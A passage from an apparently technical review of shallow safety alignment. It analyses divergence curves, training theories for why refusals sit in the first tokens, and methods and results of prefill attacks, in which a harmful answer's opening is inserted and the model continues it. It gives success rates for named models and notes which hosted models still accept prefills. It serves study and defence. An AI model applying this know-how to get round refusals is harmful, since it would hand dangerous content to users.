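If the unit is nats, a divergence of 0.5 is still large. In the two-outcome example, a base model that gives the refusal token a probability of 0.05 would differ by 0.5 nats from an aligned model that gives it about 0.38. A model with a 38% chance of starting to refuse at each token would abandon 99% of harmful answers within ten tokens. Yet the aligned model in the comparison fulfilled 90.1% of harmful requests when Bach and colleagues prefilled its answers, so most of the late divergence probably comes from something other than refusal.

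Their analysis of individual tokens suggests what that might be. They call a token "base-favoured" if the base model gives it a higher probability than the aligned model does:

$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})\}$$

In the first three positions, there are 45 base-favoured tokens for harmful requests with an inserted opening and 30 for harmless requests. From about the fifteenth position on, the counts are 35 and 25. The most frequent of these tokens are punctuation, special tokens and common words, few of them harmful in themselves, so much of the divergence seems to reflect formatting and style.

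Counts of base-favoured tokens can't show on their own that safety training is incomplete, though Bach and colleagues treat such tokens as a sign of it. Probabilities sum to one, so whenever the two models' probabilities differ, some tokens must be more likely under the base model. Even an ideal model that put all its probability on the first word of a refusal would make every other token base-favoured. The count also depends on a cutoff. Llama 3 models have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so counts of 25 to 45 must come from some shortlist, and a longer one would presumably give higher counts.

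The models may also be mismatched. For the token counts, the paper lists Llama-3.1-8B as the base model but Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the aligned one. If this is not a mistake, some of the difference between them comes from the change of version. Still, penalising base-favoured tokens during generation made prefills fail far more often, so the difference between the two models is somewhat informative about safety, even where the tokens seem unrelated to it.

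### Curves on other texts

Three other papers report curves that stay high for longer or peak later. They also score different kinds of text, which makes the curves hard to compare.

In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce over-refusal by training base models on a general chat dataset plus helpful answers to harmless requests that sound alarming. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the trained models' divergence from the base model stayed high beyond the first five tokens, well above that of the official instruction-tuned versions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the divergence started higher and also stayed above that of the official version. They conclude that their training produces deeper alignment.

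But the scored text consisted of 1,000 refusals of requests from the paper's own dataset of harmless prompts. A model trained to answer such requests should give a refusal's tokens low probability at every position. High late divergence could mean that the model still favors tokens that would turn the refusal into an answer, which is almost the opposite of a deep refusal. It could also reflect the new, more structured style of the training examples. The paper's attack tests, which include prefills, are better evidence of safety. The training improved or preserved the models' resistance to every attack tested.

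*ShallowDefend* uses a chat model as its reference instead of a pretrained base model. It compares three versions of the chat model: the original, one with instructions to assess the request and state a decision, and one with both the instructions and further training. The divergence between the last two, which isolates the effect of the training, grows over the positions where the model would normally write its assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. From the first token on, both versions with the instructions differ sharply from the original.

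A late peak makes sense for a model that assesses the request first, and anyone looking only at the first five tokens would miss it. The curve can't show what happens after a decision, though, because the two versions scored the original chat model's reply, which contains no assessment or decision. This weakens the paper's explanation for the fade, which is that the two versions converge because the decision has largely settled the response. The paper takes the position of the decision from other responses, which the models wrote themselves.

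*SAVeR²* compares reasoning models before and after safety training. The divergence between the two versions stays high throughout responses in a safety dataset and low throughout responses in a general one. The general dataset is a useful control because divergence would be high on both if training had changed the model's style everywhere. The control doesn't rule out a change of style limited to safety topics, though, and the training does teach a fixed pattern of safety reasoning for harmful requests.

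The average in *SAVeR²* also covers different responses at different positions, because each position includes only the responses long enough to reach it. Suppose 60 short responses have a divergence of 0.2 at every position and 40 long ones have a divergence of 1.0. The average is 0.52 until the short responses end, and then it jumps to 1.0, although the divergence within each response stays the same.

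| Work | Reference model | Text that both models read | Where divergence is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Pretrained base model | Harmful answers by another model | First few tokens |
| Bach and colleagues | Pretrained base model | Text generated during the test | Early, with about 0.5 left later |
| Zhang and colleagues, *FalseReject* | Pretrained base model | Refusals of harmless requests | Early and late |
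| *ShallowDefend* | Chat model with new instructions only | Original chat model's replies to attacks | Near the usual place of the decision |
| *SAVeR²* | Reasoning model before safety training | Responses in a safety dataset | Throughout |

### Reading a high or low curve

A high value means training changed a prediction, whether or not the change made the model safer. Suppose two models are equally willing to continue a harmful list, but the aligned model starts the next item with a number (probability 0.98) and the base model starts it with a dash (0.90). The divergence is 2.16 nats, the same as in the refusal example. If training damaged a model so badly that it wrote gibberish, its curve would be high at every position.

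A low divergence can also mislead, because small differences at every position can add up to a deep refusal. Suppose that at each position of a harmful answer, the aligned model has a 2% chance of breaking off to refuse and the base model has a 0.1% chance. The divergence is only 0.04 nats per position, which would look like a flat line next to an early peak of 2 nats. But over 100 tokens, the aligned model would break off 87% of the time and the base model 10% of the time.

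Averaging over requests also hides differences between them. An average of 0.5 nats at late token positions could mean a moderate change on every request, or a change of 2 nats on a quarter of them and none on the rest. In the second case, the model might have deep refusals for some topics and shallow ones for others. Plotting a separate curve for each type of harm would show whether it does.

Computing the curve also requires both models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the models must share that vocabulary. Outsiders can't compute it for a commercial model if its developer keeps the base version private. When the reference is a chat model, as in *ShallowDefend*, the curve shows only what the latest round of training added, not the refusals the reference model had already learned.

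A divergence curve is best read together with a test of behaviour. Qi and colleagues provide both for Llama-2-7B-Chat. After they retrained the model to recover from harmful openings, divergence at later tokens rose and prefill attacks succeeded much less often. This supports the idea that divergence at later tokens can reflect deeper refusal, at least when the training directly targets recovery.

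### Log-probabilities and ranks

KL divergence is never negative, so it can't show whether training made a harmful token more or less likely. The change in that token's log-probability can:

$$\ell_t = \log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In the worked example, if the answer contains the harmful token, $\ell_t$ is about −3.81 at the first position and −0.01 at the later one. Training suppressed the harmful opening but barely changed the continuation. The values of $\ell_t$ add up to the change in the log-probability of the whole answer, so a researcher can calculate what share of the total suppression comes from the first five tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* uses a measure of this kind.

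The calculation needs only one probability per model at each position, but it covers only one wording of the answer. Training might make "Step" less likely as the first word and "First" more likely without making the model safer. KL divergence compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, so it would reflect both changes, but it would not show which of them matters.

Another option is to plot the aligned model's loss on each token, $-\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, without the base model. Qi and colleagues did this for the 100 harmful examples in their fine-tuning experiment. Before fine-tuning, the loss was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. This fits shallow alignment, but the start of any answer is hard to predict because there are so many ways to begin. Without a base model, one can't tell how much of the higher loss comes from safety training.

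Under greedy decoding, token ranks reflect what a user sees more closely than divergence does. With only two possible tokens, one refusing and one helping, training that raises the refusal token's probability from 0.45 to 0.55 switches the model from helping to refusing, yet the divergence is just 0.02 nats. If training instead lowers that probability from 0.98 to 0.60, the divergence is 0.90 nats, but the model still refuses.

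Bach and colleagues record the overlap between the two models' 100 most likely tokens. This measure ignores order within the list, so the overlap can be complete even if the top two tokens are swapped. They also record the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model with the average of the two. It is symmetric and can't exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, so a few tokens with almost no probability under the base model can't dominate it as they can the KL divergence. For the first position in the worked example, it is 0.48 nats.

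## Theory: why safety training mostly changes the first tokens

Divergence curves show where training changed a model, but they don't explain why so much of the change is at the start of the response. Qi and colleagues attribute this to training data that contain almost no refusals beginning partway through a harmful answer. Lyu and colleagues argue that a base model can already finish a refusal once it has begun, so training has little to change after the opening. Bach and colleagues claim that the training signal weakens at later positions. Developers can add the missing examples if the data are the cause, but this might not help much if the training signal is weak at later positions whatever the data.

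### Missing examples

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example responses, many of them written by people. People normally refuse a request at the start of a response. They don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then decline to finish it, so these examples don't train the model to stop partway through one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own responses, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. But a model that has learned to open with a refusal seldom writes a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises the text that follows one. If a model starts a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, only about ten of 10,000 training responses could teach it to refuse after a harmful opening. Penalising those ten also makes harmful openings rarer, so the next 10,000 responses contain even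 fewer. Qi and colleagues see a link to the problem of exploration in reinforcement learning, but leave it for later work.

One comparison by Lyu and colleagues supports the data explanation. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, mixed with harmless ones. When the training refusals came straight after the request, as they usually do in safety training, prefills of 25 harmful tokens still succeeded 75.3% of the time. When the refusals came after 50 tokens of a harmful answer, a kind of example the usual data lacks, the rate was 3.8%.

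The explanation is less complete for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. In safety training, the rejected response can be a whole harmful answer, so the data include late harmful tokens. Qi, Qiu and colleagues report in *Shallow Preference Signals* that the signal distinguishing preferred responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. Still, DPO trains against every token of the rejected answer, so a lack of examples can't explain why the probabilities of the late tokens would barely change.

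### Refusals that continue themselves

Lyu and colleagues' explanation starts from a property they call autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of responses if, for each response and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ after which the model is nearly certain of every next token:

$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1} \mid x, y_{:t}) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Computer code is an example, since the start of a program often leaves few sensible ways to continue. Lyu and colleagues assume the same is true of refusals and harmful answers. They base this partly on the experiment in which prefilling the first words of a refusal made base models much safer.

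Training on a token changes a model little if the model already gives that token a high probability. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the model gives the correct one probability $p$. The softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, has a derivative of $p(1-p)$ with respect to that token's score. This is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so the same small change in the score changes the probability about 25 times less. Training minimises $-\log p$, whose derivative with respect to the score has size $1-p$, which falls from 0.5 to 0.01 between the same two values of $p$.

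Lemma 1 extends this to a full vocabulary. Let $A_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of every token's probability with respect to every token's score, and let $\|\cdot\|_F$ be the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Proposition 2.1 then adds a limit $C$ on how strongly the model's weights $\theta$ affect the scores. For positions after $t_c$, the two results are

$$\|A_t\|_F < \sqrt{2\epsilon} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \|\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{:t})\|_F < C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$$

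Proposition 2.2 applies these bounds to training. In supervised fine-tuning, each late token of a refusal contributes at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}/(1-\epsilon)$ to the gradient, the direction and size of the change that training makes to the weights. This bound doesn't apply to the first tokens, and a base model that tends to comply gives them low probability, so most of the update comes from them.

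The same bound covers DPO because the assumption also applies to harmful answers. If the base model gives the next harmful token a probability of 0.99, the pressure to lower it starts at 0.01 on the scale above. A training pair can therefore contain a whole harmful answer and still teach the model little beyond the answer's opening, which the data explanation doesn't account for.

### How far the proof reaches

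Real base models are much less certain than the proof requires. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and harmful answers to 256 requests. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then levelled off for both kinds of response. But they argue that values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, where many wordings mean the same thing, and describe the result as support for a "soft" version of the assumption.

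The bounds don't extend to that soft version. $\|A_t\|_F$ can never exceed 0.5, whatever the probabilities, so the bound $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ gives no information once it reaches 0.5, which happens when the model gives the next token a probability of 0.875. At a probability of 0.5, the bound is 1.

There are also far more late tokens than early ones. In the two-token example, five opening tokens with a probability of 0.1 contribute 0.9 each, or 4.5 in total. Three hundred later tokens with a probability of 0.5 could contribute up to 150 if they all changed the weights in the same direction. With a probability of 0.99, they could still contribute up to 3.

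In practice, the later contributions probably mostly cancel out. Suppose that half of the training refusals continue with "your request" and half with "this request", and that the base model gives "your" and "this" a probability of 0.5 each. The two kinds of example then push the scores equally in opposite directions, so the average push is zero. More generally, the average gradient on the scores is the difference between the model's probabilities and the frequencies in the data. It is therefore small whenever the base model predicts the range of continuations about right, even if no single continuation is nearly certain. This condition is more plausible than near-certainty and leads to much the same conclusion for refusals, but Lyu and colleagues don't prove that version.

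The opening tokens are less likely to cancel out, because so many refusals start the same way. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, analyses the loss on the first token of a refusal. Its gradient with respect to the model's final activation is

$$g = -w_r + Wp$$

where $w_r$ is the output vector for the refusal's first token, $W$ holds the output vectors for all tokens, and $p$ is the model's current prediction. If every refusal starts with the same token, every example has the same $w_r$, and the gradients tend to reinforce each other.

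Labunets measures this concentration with the stable rank, roughly the number of directions a set of vectors spreads across. For the target tokens, it is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. Both of Llama-2-7B-Chat's stock phrases start with "I", so a training set of refusals like its own would have a stable rank close to 1. In OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an open model with one billion parameters, the activation changes that this loss produces partly align with the refusal direction. This is evidence from only one small model, but it fits the idea that the opening dominates because its gradients point in similar directions across examples.

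Proposition 2.2 concerns the first training step. Theorem 2.1 extends it to many steps, but only if the total change to the weights stays small. The maximum learning rate is inversely proportional to the number of steps, so training for longer doesn't allow a larger total change.

The same restriction limits how much the opening can change. Suppose the base model is 99% certain of later tokens, and the theorem allows predictions there to change by up to 0.1. If the scores at early positions are no more sensitive to the weights than the scores at late ones, the probability of any first token can change by at most about 0.16. Safety training evidently changes the opening more than that, because it turns base models that usually comply into chat models that nearly always open with a refusal. The theorem therefore explains how training begins better than it explains how a finished model came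 about.

Later in training, DPO could suppress a late harmful token faster, because the pressure on the token grows from 0.01 to 0.1 as its probability falls from 0.99 to 0.9. But DPO also gives a pair less weight as the model learns to separate the two responses, and changing the opening tokens might separate them enough to reduce that weight before the later tokens change much.

### Whether gradients fade with position

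Bach and colleagues give two arguments for why a model would learn less at later tokens. The first is that early tokens have shorter chains of dependency, while the signal from later tokens is diluted in attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The second is that early tokens influence all later predictions, so they receive a training signal from many parts of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only to its own prediction.

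They define the quantity that would test this, the size of the gradient at each position:

$$\text{GradMag}(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\|_2$$

But they report no values for it. They instead measured two results of training, the number of base-favoured tokens and the divergence between models. Both decline with position, but any of the explanations would predict that.

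Bach and colleagues' argument about path length also seems wrong for the transformers they study. During training, a transformer processes all positions in a response in parallel. The prediction at position 300 passes through the same number of layers as the prediction at position 1, and attention connects it directly to every earlier token. A longer context might dilute the signal, but someone would have to measure that. Bach and colleagues are right that early activations receive gradients from later predictions, but those gradients train the model to predict the later tokens better, and all positions share the same weights.

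Qi and colleagues successfully retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat with refusals that began after up to 100 harmful tokens. The model should have struggled to learn this if gradients faded badly with position. The *ShallowDefend* divergence curve peaks late, which is another case in which training changed later positions most. Both results suggest that where training changes a model depends heavily on where the training examples require a change.

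Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position, but during harmful fine-tuning, which undoes safety training. The gradients were much larger for the first few tokens, where the loss was also higher. That fits Lyu and colleagues' account, in which tokens the model assigns low probability produce large gradients, but it doesn't exclude an effect of position. A better test would compare early and late tokens that the model assigns equal probability. Bach and colleagues' account predicts smaller gradients for the late tokens, while autoregressive consistency gives no reason to expect a difference.

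### Reinforcement learning and where harm is settled

Lyu and colleagues' proof covers supervised fine-tuning and DPO, in which the training text is fixed. In RLHF, the model writes the text, and the reward usually applies to the whole response. In *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, Young (2026) works out how much of the training signal reaches each position under RLHF.

Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished response, given its first $t$ tokens. Each new token raises or lowers this expectation, and the changes add up to the difference between the response's actual harm and the average. Young calls the average squared change at position $t$ the "harm information" $I_t$. The sum of $I_t$ over all positions is the total variance in harm. The gradient of expected harm splits up in a similar way:

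$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\text{Harm}] = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\left[\text{Cov}\left(h_t,\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)\right]$$

The covariance at a position is zero if every possible next token leads to the same expected harm. Young calls the position after which harm is determined the "harm horizon" and proves that later positions contribute nothing to this gradient.

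Suppose a model starts a harmful answer 2% of the time. It finishes 95% of those answers and recovers by refusing partway through the rest. If its refusals never lead to harm, the total variance in harm is 0.0186, of which 0.0177 comes from the first token. The first token therefore carries about 95% of the harm information. If the model recovered from half of the harmful answers it started, that share would fall to about half. A model that seldom recovers gets little training signal about recovering, which helps keep its refusals shallow. This argument puts Qi and colleagues' point about RLHF in mathematical terms.

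Young's conclusion that standard objectives can't produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them, is too strong because it depends on an exact harm horizon, which a real language model doesn't have. The softmax gives every token some probability, so harmful text can always follow a refusal, and a harmful start can always end in one. Young also proves a weaker result without assuming an exact horizon, which is that the squared size of the gradient at a position is at most $I_t$ times a constant. Where $I_t$ is small, this bound still allows a small gradient, which enough training, or deliberate sampling of harmful openings, could use.

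Because a model uses the same weights at every position, training that changes the first token can also alter predictions at position 200. Young therefore predicts that an aligned model may differ from its base model at late positions without being any better at recovering from a harmful opening. Bach and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1 8B seem to fit this prediction, since prefills usually succeeded even though the models diverged at late positions. Young also proves that such side effects are irrelevant to safety, but the proof averages over responses that the model writes itself. A prefill puts the model in a position it would almost never reach on its own, where the effects of training on openings may or may not carry over.

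### Models that don't write from left to right

Researchers can use diffusion language models to separate the order in which tokens are written from their position in the response. These models start with a fully masked response. At each step, they predict all the masked tokens and fix some of them, so the first token they fix can be in the middle of the response.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, studied two such models, LLaDA and Dream. Typical refusal words were most often the top candidates within the first 8% of steps and the first 2–8% of positions. The team then placed a short agreeable phrase at different points in a 128-token response before the model had filled in anything. For LLaDA's aligned version, the attack success rate rose from 1.3% without the phrase to 93.9% with it at the very start and 29.7% with it three quarters of the way through. For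 Dream, the rate rose from 1.9% to 74.1% and 5.1%, respectively.

So the start of the response matters a lot even when the model doesn't have to write it first. Left-to-right generation alone can't explain this, but the convention of putting a refusal at the start could, since diffusion models learn from text that follows it. The LLaDA results also suggest that something like autoregressive consistency exists outside autoregressive models. A phrase near the end of the response still made harmful answers far more common, presumably because the model fitted the rest of the text around it. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues fixed a single refusal word at different steps in the base versions of both models. Fixing the word very early made the responses safer, but fixing it after about the eighth step had little effect.

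## Tests that resume from a partly written harmful answer

If a model's alignment is shallow, it should seldom return to refusing once a harmful answer is under way. Researchers can test this by writing the start of a harmful answer for the model, called a prefill, and seeing whether the model refuses to continue. Repeating the test with longer prefills gives a curve of refusal rate against prefill depth.

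### Running the test

The tester collects $N$ harmful requests and a long harmful answer to each. For a chosen depth $d$, the tester places the first $d$ tokens of each answer at the start of the model's turn, lets the model continue, and checks whether it goes back to refusing. The refusal rate at that depth is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(d)$$

where $r_i(d)$ is 1 if the model refuses request $i$ after $d$ tokens of the harmful answer, and 0 if it doesn't. At $d = 0$ the model receives only the request, so $R(0)$ is the ordinary refusal rate. The tester then repeats this at other depths and plots the results.

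The software has to leave the model's turn open after the prefill. If it closes the turn and begins a new one, it adds an assistant header, and Zhang and colleagues found that a header partway through a harmful answer often brings the refusal back. This mistake could shift the whole curve and lead a tester to greatly overestimate the model's refusal depth.

Models also divide text into tokens differently. The same paragraph might be 100 tokens for one model and 120 for another, so two models tested at a depth of 100 may be given different amounts of text. A cut at exactly $d$ tokens usually falls in the middle of a sentence, and the model may complete that sentence before refusing.

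### Summarising the curve

Suppose that a model refuses 98% of harmful requests without a prefill, 70% after 10 tokens, 40% after 25 and 10% after 100. These numbers are invented. One way to summarise them is the half-depth, the depth at which the refusal rate has dropped to half its starting value. Half of 98% is 49%, which the model reaches somewhere between 10 and 25 tokens. On a straight line between those two points, the rate drops by 2 percentage points per token, so

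$$d_{1/2} = 10 + \frac{70 - 49}{2} = 20.5$$

or about 20 tokens. The half-depth is an illustration, not a standard measure. Qi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues report rates at particular depths instead.

The half-depth also depends on which depths the tester chose. With results only at 0 and 100 tokens, the same straight-line method would give 56 tokens, nearly three times as many. Sampling error also affects the half-depth. If the 40% came from 100 requests, its 95% interval would be about 31% to 50%, which alone could put the half-depth anywhere from 18 to 26 tokens.

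The average refusal rate depends on how many tokens the test covers. In this example, the average between 0 and 100 tokens is about 35%. If the tester continued to 1,000 tokens and the rate stayed at 10%, the average would drop to about 13% for the same model. A developer who wants dependable refusals might care more about the depth at which the rate drops below 90%, which is about 3 tokens here.

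$R(d)$ can rise with depth because each depth in a prefill test is a separate experiment. A model could fulfil a request after 25 tokens and refuse it after 100, perhaps because the harm is more obvious by then. $R(d)$ otherwise looks like a survival curve, which shows what share of a single group of patients is still alive at each point in time and so can only go down.

When the tester looks for a refusal only in the next few tokens, $R(d)$ is closer to what statisticians call a hazard, the chance that something happens in the next interval given that it hasn't happened yet. Two models with the same $R(d)$ curve can finish very different shares of long harmful answers. Suppose that at every depth, a model has a 10% refusal rate over the next 50 tokens. A 3,500-token answer contains 70 such stretches. If each one is an independent chance to stop, the model finishes fewer than one in 1,000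 harmful answers, because $0.9^{70}$ is about 0.0006. If the model instead refuses the same 10% of requests at every depth, it finishes the other 90%.

### Refusal rates of unmodified models

In 2024, Qi and colleagues ran an early version of this test by prefilling Llama-2-7B-Chat with the start of a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI request. Without a prefill, the model fulfilled almost none of the requests. It fulfilled 42.1% with a prefill of 5 tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, and the change between 20 and 40 tokens was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

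These results are now mainly of historical interest because the model dates from 2023. Subtracting them from 100% doesn't give refusal rates. Only the most harmful responses counted as fulfilments, so the remaining 43% at 40 tokens may include partial help as well as refusals. The safety tests also used Llama 2's official system prompt, which stresses safety, and the model might have done worse without it.

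In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues published results for much longer prefills, of up to 2,500 tokens. They tested nine open models, ranging from 2 billion to about 120 billion parameters, and Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4. The requests came from the AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI collections. After each prefill, a script searched the next 50 tokens for a stock refusal phrase.

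On AdvBench, a prefill of 25 tokens reduced the refusal rate from nearly 100% to below 10% in several open models, including gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% at 100 tokens. Across all four collections, it fell towards 0–15% as the prefills grew longer.

Zhang and colleagues report that after a 500-token harmful prefill, Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT refused 0.4% of AdvBench requests, 1.3% of HEx-PHI requests and none from the other two collections. Without a prefill, the same model refused 14% of the harmless but alarming-sounding requests in XSTest, so it was more likely to refuse one of these than to abandon a harmful answer after 500 tokens.

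| Study | Model | Requests | Prefill depth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | HEx-PHI | 5 tokens | 42.1% fulfilled |
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | HEx-PHI | 40 tokens | 57.0% fulfilled |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several open models | AdvBench | 25 tokens | Under 10% refused |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | AdvBench | 100 tokens | Under 25% refused |
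| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B-IT | All four collections | 500 tokens | 0–1.3% refused |

In reporting these figures, Zhang and colleagues use "Base Model" for the unmodified aligned model, not for the model before safety training.

In both studies, a few dozen tokens are enough to defeat many refusals, but it is unclear exactly where the drop happens. A straight line from 100% at 0 tokens to 10% at 25 would give a half-depth of about 14 tokens. If those models behave like Llama-2-7B-Chat, though, much of the drop comes in the first five tokens, and the true half-depth is smaller. Testing at 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 tokens would settle this with less compute than testing at 1,000 and 2,500.

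Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tested many more models in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. They found that prefills worked against every open-weight model family they tested, and that larger models were generally no more resistant than smaller ones.

$R(d)$ also covers only prefills that are harmful from the start. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage can redirect a model even after a long stretch of refusal, so a model with a high $R(d)$ at every depth might still fail this way.

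### Harmful answers from another model

A well-aligned model rarely writes long harmful answers, so testers get them elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues, like Qi and colleagues before them, got them from a GPT model that no longer refused. Its answers averaged about 3,600 to 3,800 tokens, depending on the collection, and roughly three quarters were longer than 2,900, so most were long enough for the deepest prefill. If any were too short, the last point on the curve covers a slightly different set of requests from the first.

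The tested model would probably have worded these answers differently, which could bias the result in either direction. The model may detect from the unfamiliar style that someone else inserted the text, and so be more likely to refuse. It could also be less likely to refuse, because safety training seldom includes a partial GPT-written answer in the model's own turn.

With an open model, a tester can measure how unfamiliar the prefilled text is to the model by computing the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens. If the model refuses mainly after the least probable prefills, it may be reacting to their style. The tester can also use harmful answers that the model itself wrote on the rare occasions when it failed to refuse. These answers have the right style, but they come from requests the model was already inclined to fulfil, so the measured refusal rate might be too low.

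The test is artificial in that a well-aligned model almost never starts a harmful answer on its own, so $R(d)$ does not estimate how often users will receive one. But models do sometimes give harmful answers without a prefill. Qi and colleagues also sampled responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat under varied generation settings and obtained harmful responses to 54.9% of the HEx-PHI requests. They suggest that random sampling can make the model skip its usual refusal opening, after which little prevents it from continuing the harmful answer.

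Token count is also a crude measure of how far a harmful answer has progressed. Long answers often begin by restating the question, giving a general introduction or listing headings, so one answer may contain usable instructions after 30 tokens while another contains none after 150. A model that continues the second answer is complying with the request, but the text it continues from contains no dangerous details. A better test would also measure depth from the point where each answer begins to give substantive help.

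The wording of a prefill matters even when two prefills contain equally little information. Kwon tried to restore refusals after a prefill by changing the model's activations. This worked 86% of the time after a brief opening, but only 6–12% of the time after a longer one that committed more firmly to answering. Because the second prefill was both longer and more committed, the comparison can't separate the effects of length and commitment. A tester could separate them by comparing prefills of the same length that commit to answering to different degrees.

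A refusal prevents less harm when it comes late in the answer. Anyone who can supply a 2,500-token prefill of a 3,700-token answer already has about two thirds of the text. Results at 5 or 25 tokens better indicate how easily someone could misuse the model, because writing so short a start requires little knowledge. Results at 2,500 tokens help show whether a model ever reacts to the harmful content of its own response. This was the main aim of Zhang and colleagues, who wanted to know whether models had learned a general notion of harm or only how to refuse at certain positions.

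### Short windows and stock phrases

A limit of 50 tokens gives the model about 35 to 40 English words in which to stop. A model with a 1% chance of breaking off at each token would stop within 50 tokens 39% of the time and within 500 tokens 99% of the time, so its score would depend heavily on the limit.

A longer window can count a response as a refusal even though the model may have written more harmful text before it stopped. In the example, it would write about 100 further tokens on average. The tester therefore needs to record when the model refused and what it wrote before that. Plotting the refusal rate for windows of 20, 50, 200 and 500 tokens would show whether a low $R(d)$ means that the model never recovers or that it recovers slowly.

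Phrase matching probably misses more refusals deeper into a response. Near the start, most refusals use a few stock openings. After 500 tokens of a numbered list, the model might switch to a warning, describe a legal alternative or end the response, and the phrase-matching script would count all of these as failures to refuse.

Some of the decline in $R(d)$ could then come from the scoring. Scoring is unlikely to explain most of the drop at 25 tokens, since Qi and colleagues also found that refusal failed rapidly when they used a judge that looked for harmful content instead of refusal phrases. But small differences between deep points on the curve are less reliable.

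*Refusal-Gated Decoding* offers a more informative way to label such responses. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), a paper on keeping refusals intact when sampling is more random, records whether a response had already begun to supply what the user asked for before it declined. Merely agreeing to help doesn't count. A separate label grades the whole response by how much of the request it fulfils:

- none of it
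- an alternative that the model chose instead, such as general information or a safer version
- part of it, with the rest withheld
- essentially all of it, even with warnings attached

In a prefill test, these labels would distinguish a model that stops at once from one that finishes the current step first. They would also identify a model that moves to safer content without apologizing. The tester would have to apply them to the continuation alone.

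Struppek and colleagues likewise showed their judges only the request and the text that the model added. They counted a response as harmful only if two judges agreed and one of them rated its helpfulness at least 4 out of 5. Leaving out the prefill could cause judges to miss some harm, since a continuation that starts in the middle of a list may look vague without the beginning.

Their attack success rates still aren't comparable with $R(d)$, because they made many attempts at each request. Under their broadest measure, a request counted as fulfilled if any of 115 attempts succeeded. To separate the effect of the prefills from that of repeated asking, they also sent each request 115 times without a prefill. In this baseline, one version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, gave at least one harmful response to 83% of the requests.

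### Averages over requests

A model with an $R(d)$ of 50% could refuse each request half the time, or it could always refuse half of the requests and never refuse the rest. With ten attempts per request, the first model would fulfil 99.9% of the requests at least once, while the second would fulfil only 50%. A tester can tell them apart by sampling several continuations for each request and depth, and reporting how the refusal rates vary between requests.

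As with divergence curves, the average can hide differences between types of harm. Suppose a model always refuses to continue answers about weapons, but never refuses to continue answers about fraud once they are longer than 10 tokens. If each topic makes up half of the test set, the curve drops to 50% and stays there. The model would seem to have moderately deep refusal, although this isn't true for either topic. Adding more fraud requests to the test set would also lower the curve.

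The four collections that Zhang and colleagues used differ in size and content, so they plotted a curve for each one as well as an average. For Gemma at 500 tokens, the separate curves add little because the refusal rate is close to zero on all four collections. They matter more for models and depths with intermediate refusal rates, where an average can hide large differences between collections.

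Testing the same requests at every depth allows a more sensitive comparison, because the tester can count how many requests changed from refusal to fulfilment between 10 and 25 tokens and how many changed back. If 30 changed one way and none the other, the extra tokens almost certainly mattered. A split of 45 and 15 gives the same net difference, but it shows that many individual results are unstable and that a single sample is weak evidence about any particular request.

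This test also needs a control curve for prefilled answers to harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues plotted one for their defences at depths of up to 600 tokens. A high $R(d)$ on harmful answers is a good result only if the control curve stays low at the same depths.

### Which models accept a prefill

Researchers can run prefill tests on an open-weight model for as long as its weights are available, but a company that hosts a model can refuse prefills or withdraw the model.

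Anthropic once recommended prefilling to its customers, and in 2024 Qi and colleagues pointed out that attackers could exploit it. Anthropic has since dropped the feature from newer models. According to its *Using the Messages API*, models up to the Claude 4.5 generation accept a prefill unless Anthropic has retired them, and all other models return an error. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* specifies that the restriction covers Claude 4.6 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview.

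Few of the older models are still available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4 as retired on June 15, 2026, so nobody can rerun Zhang and colleagues' test of it on Anthropic's own service. Claude Haiku 4.5 is still active. Anthropic's technical reference *Create a Message* gives the end dates for the other two models of that generation.

| Model | Prefill on Anthropic's own platforms, December 2026 |
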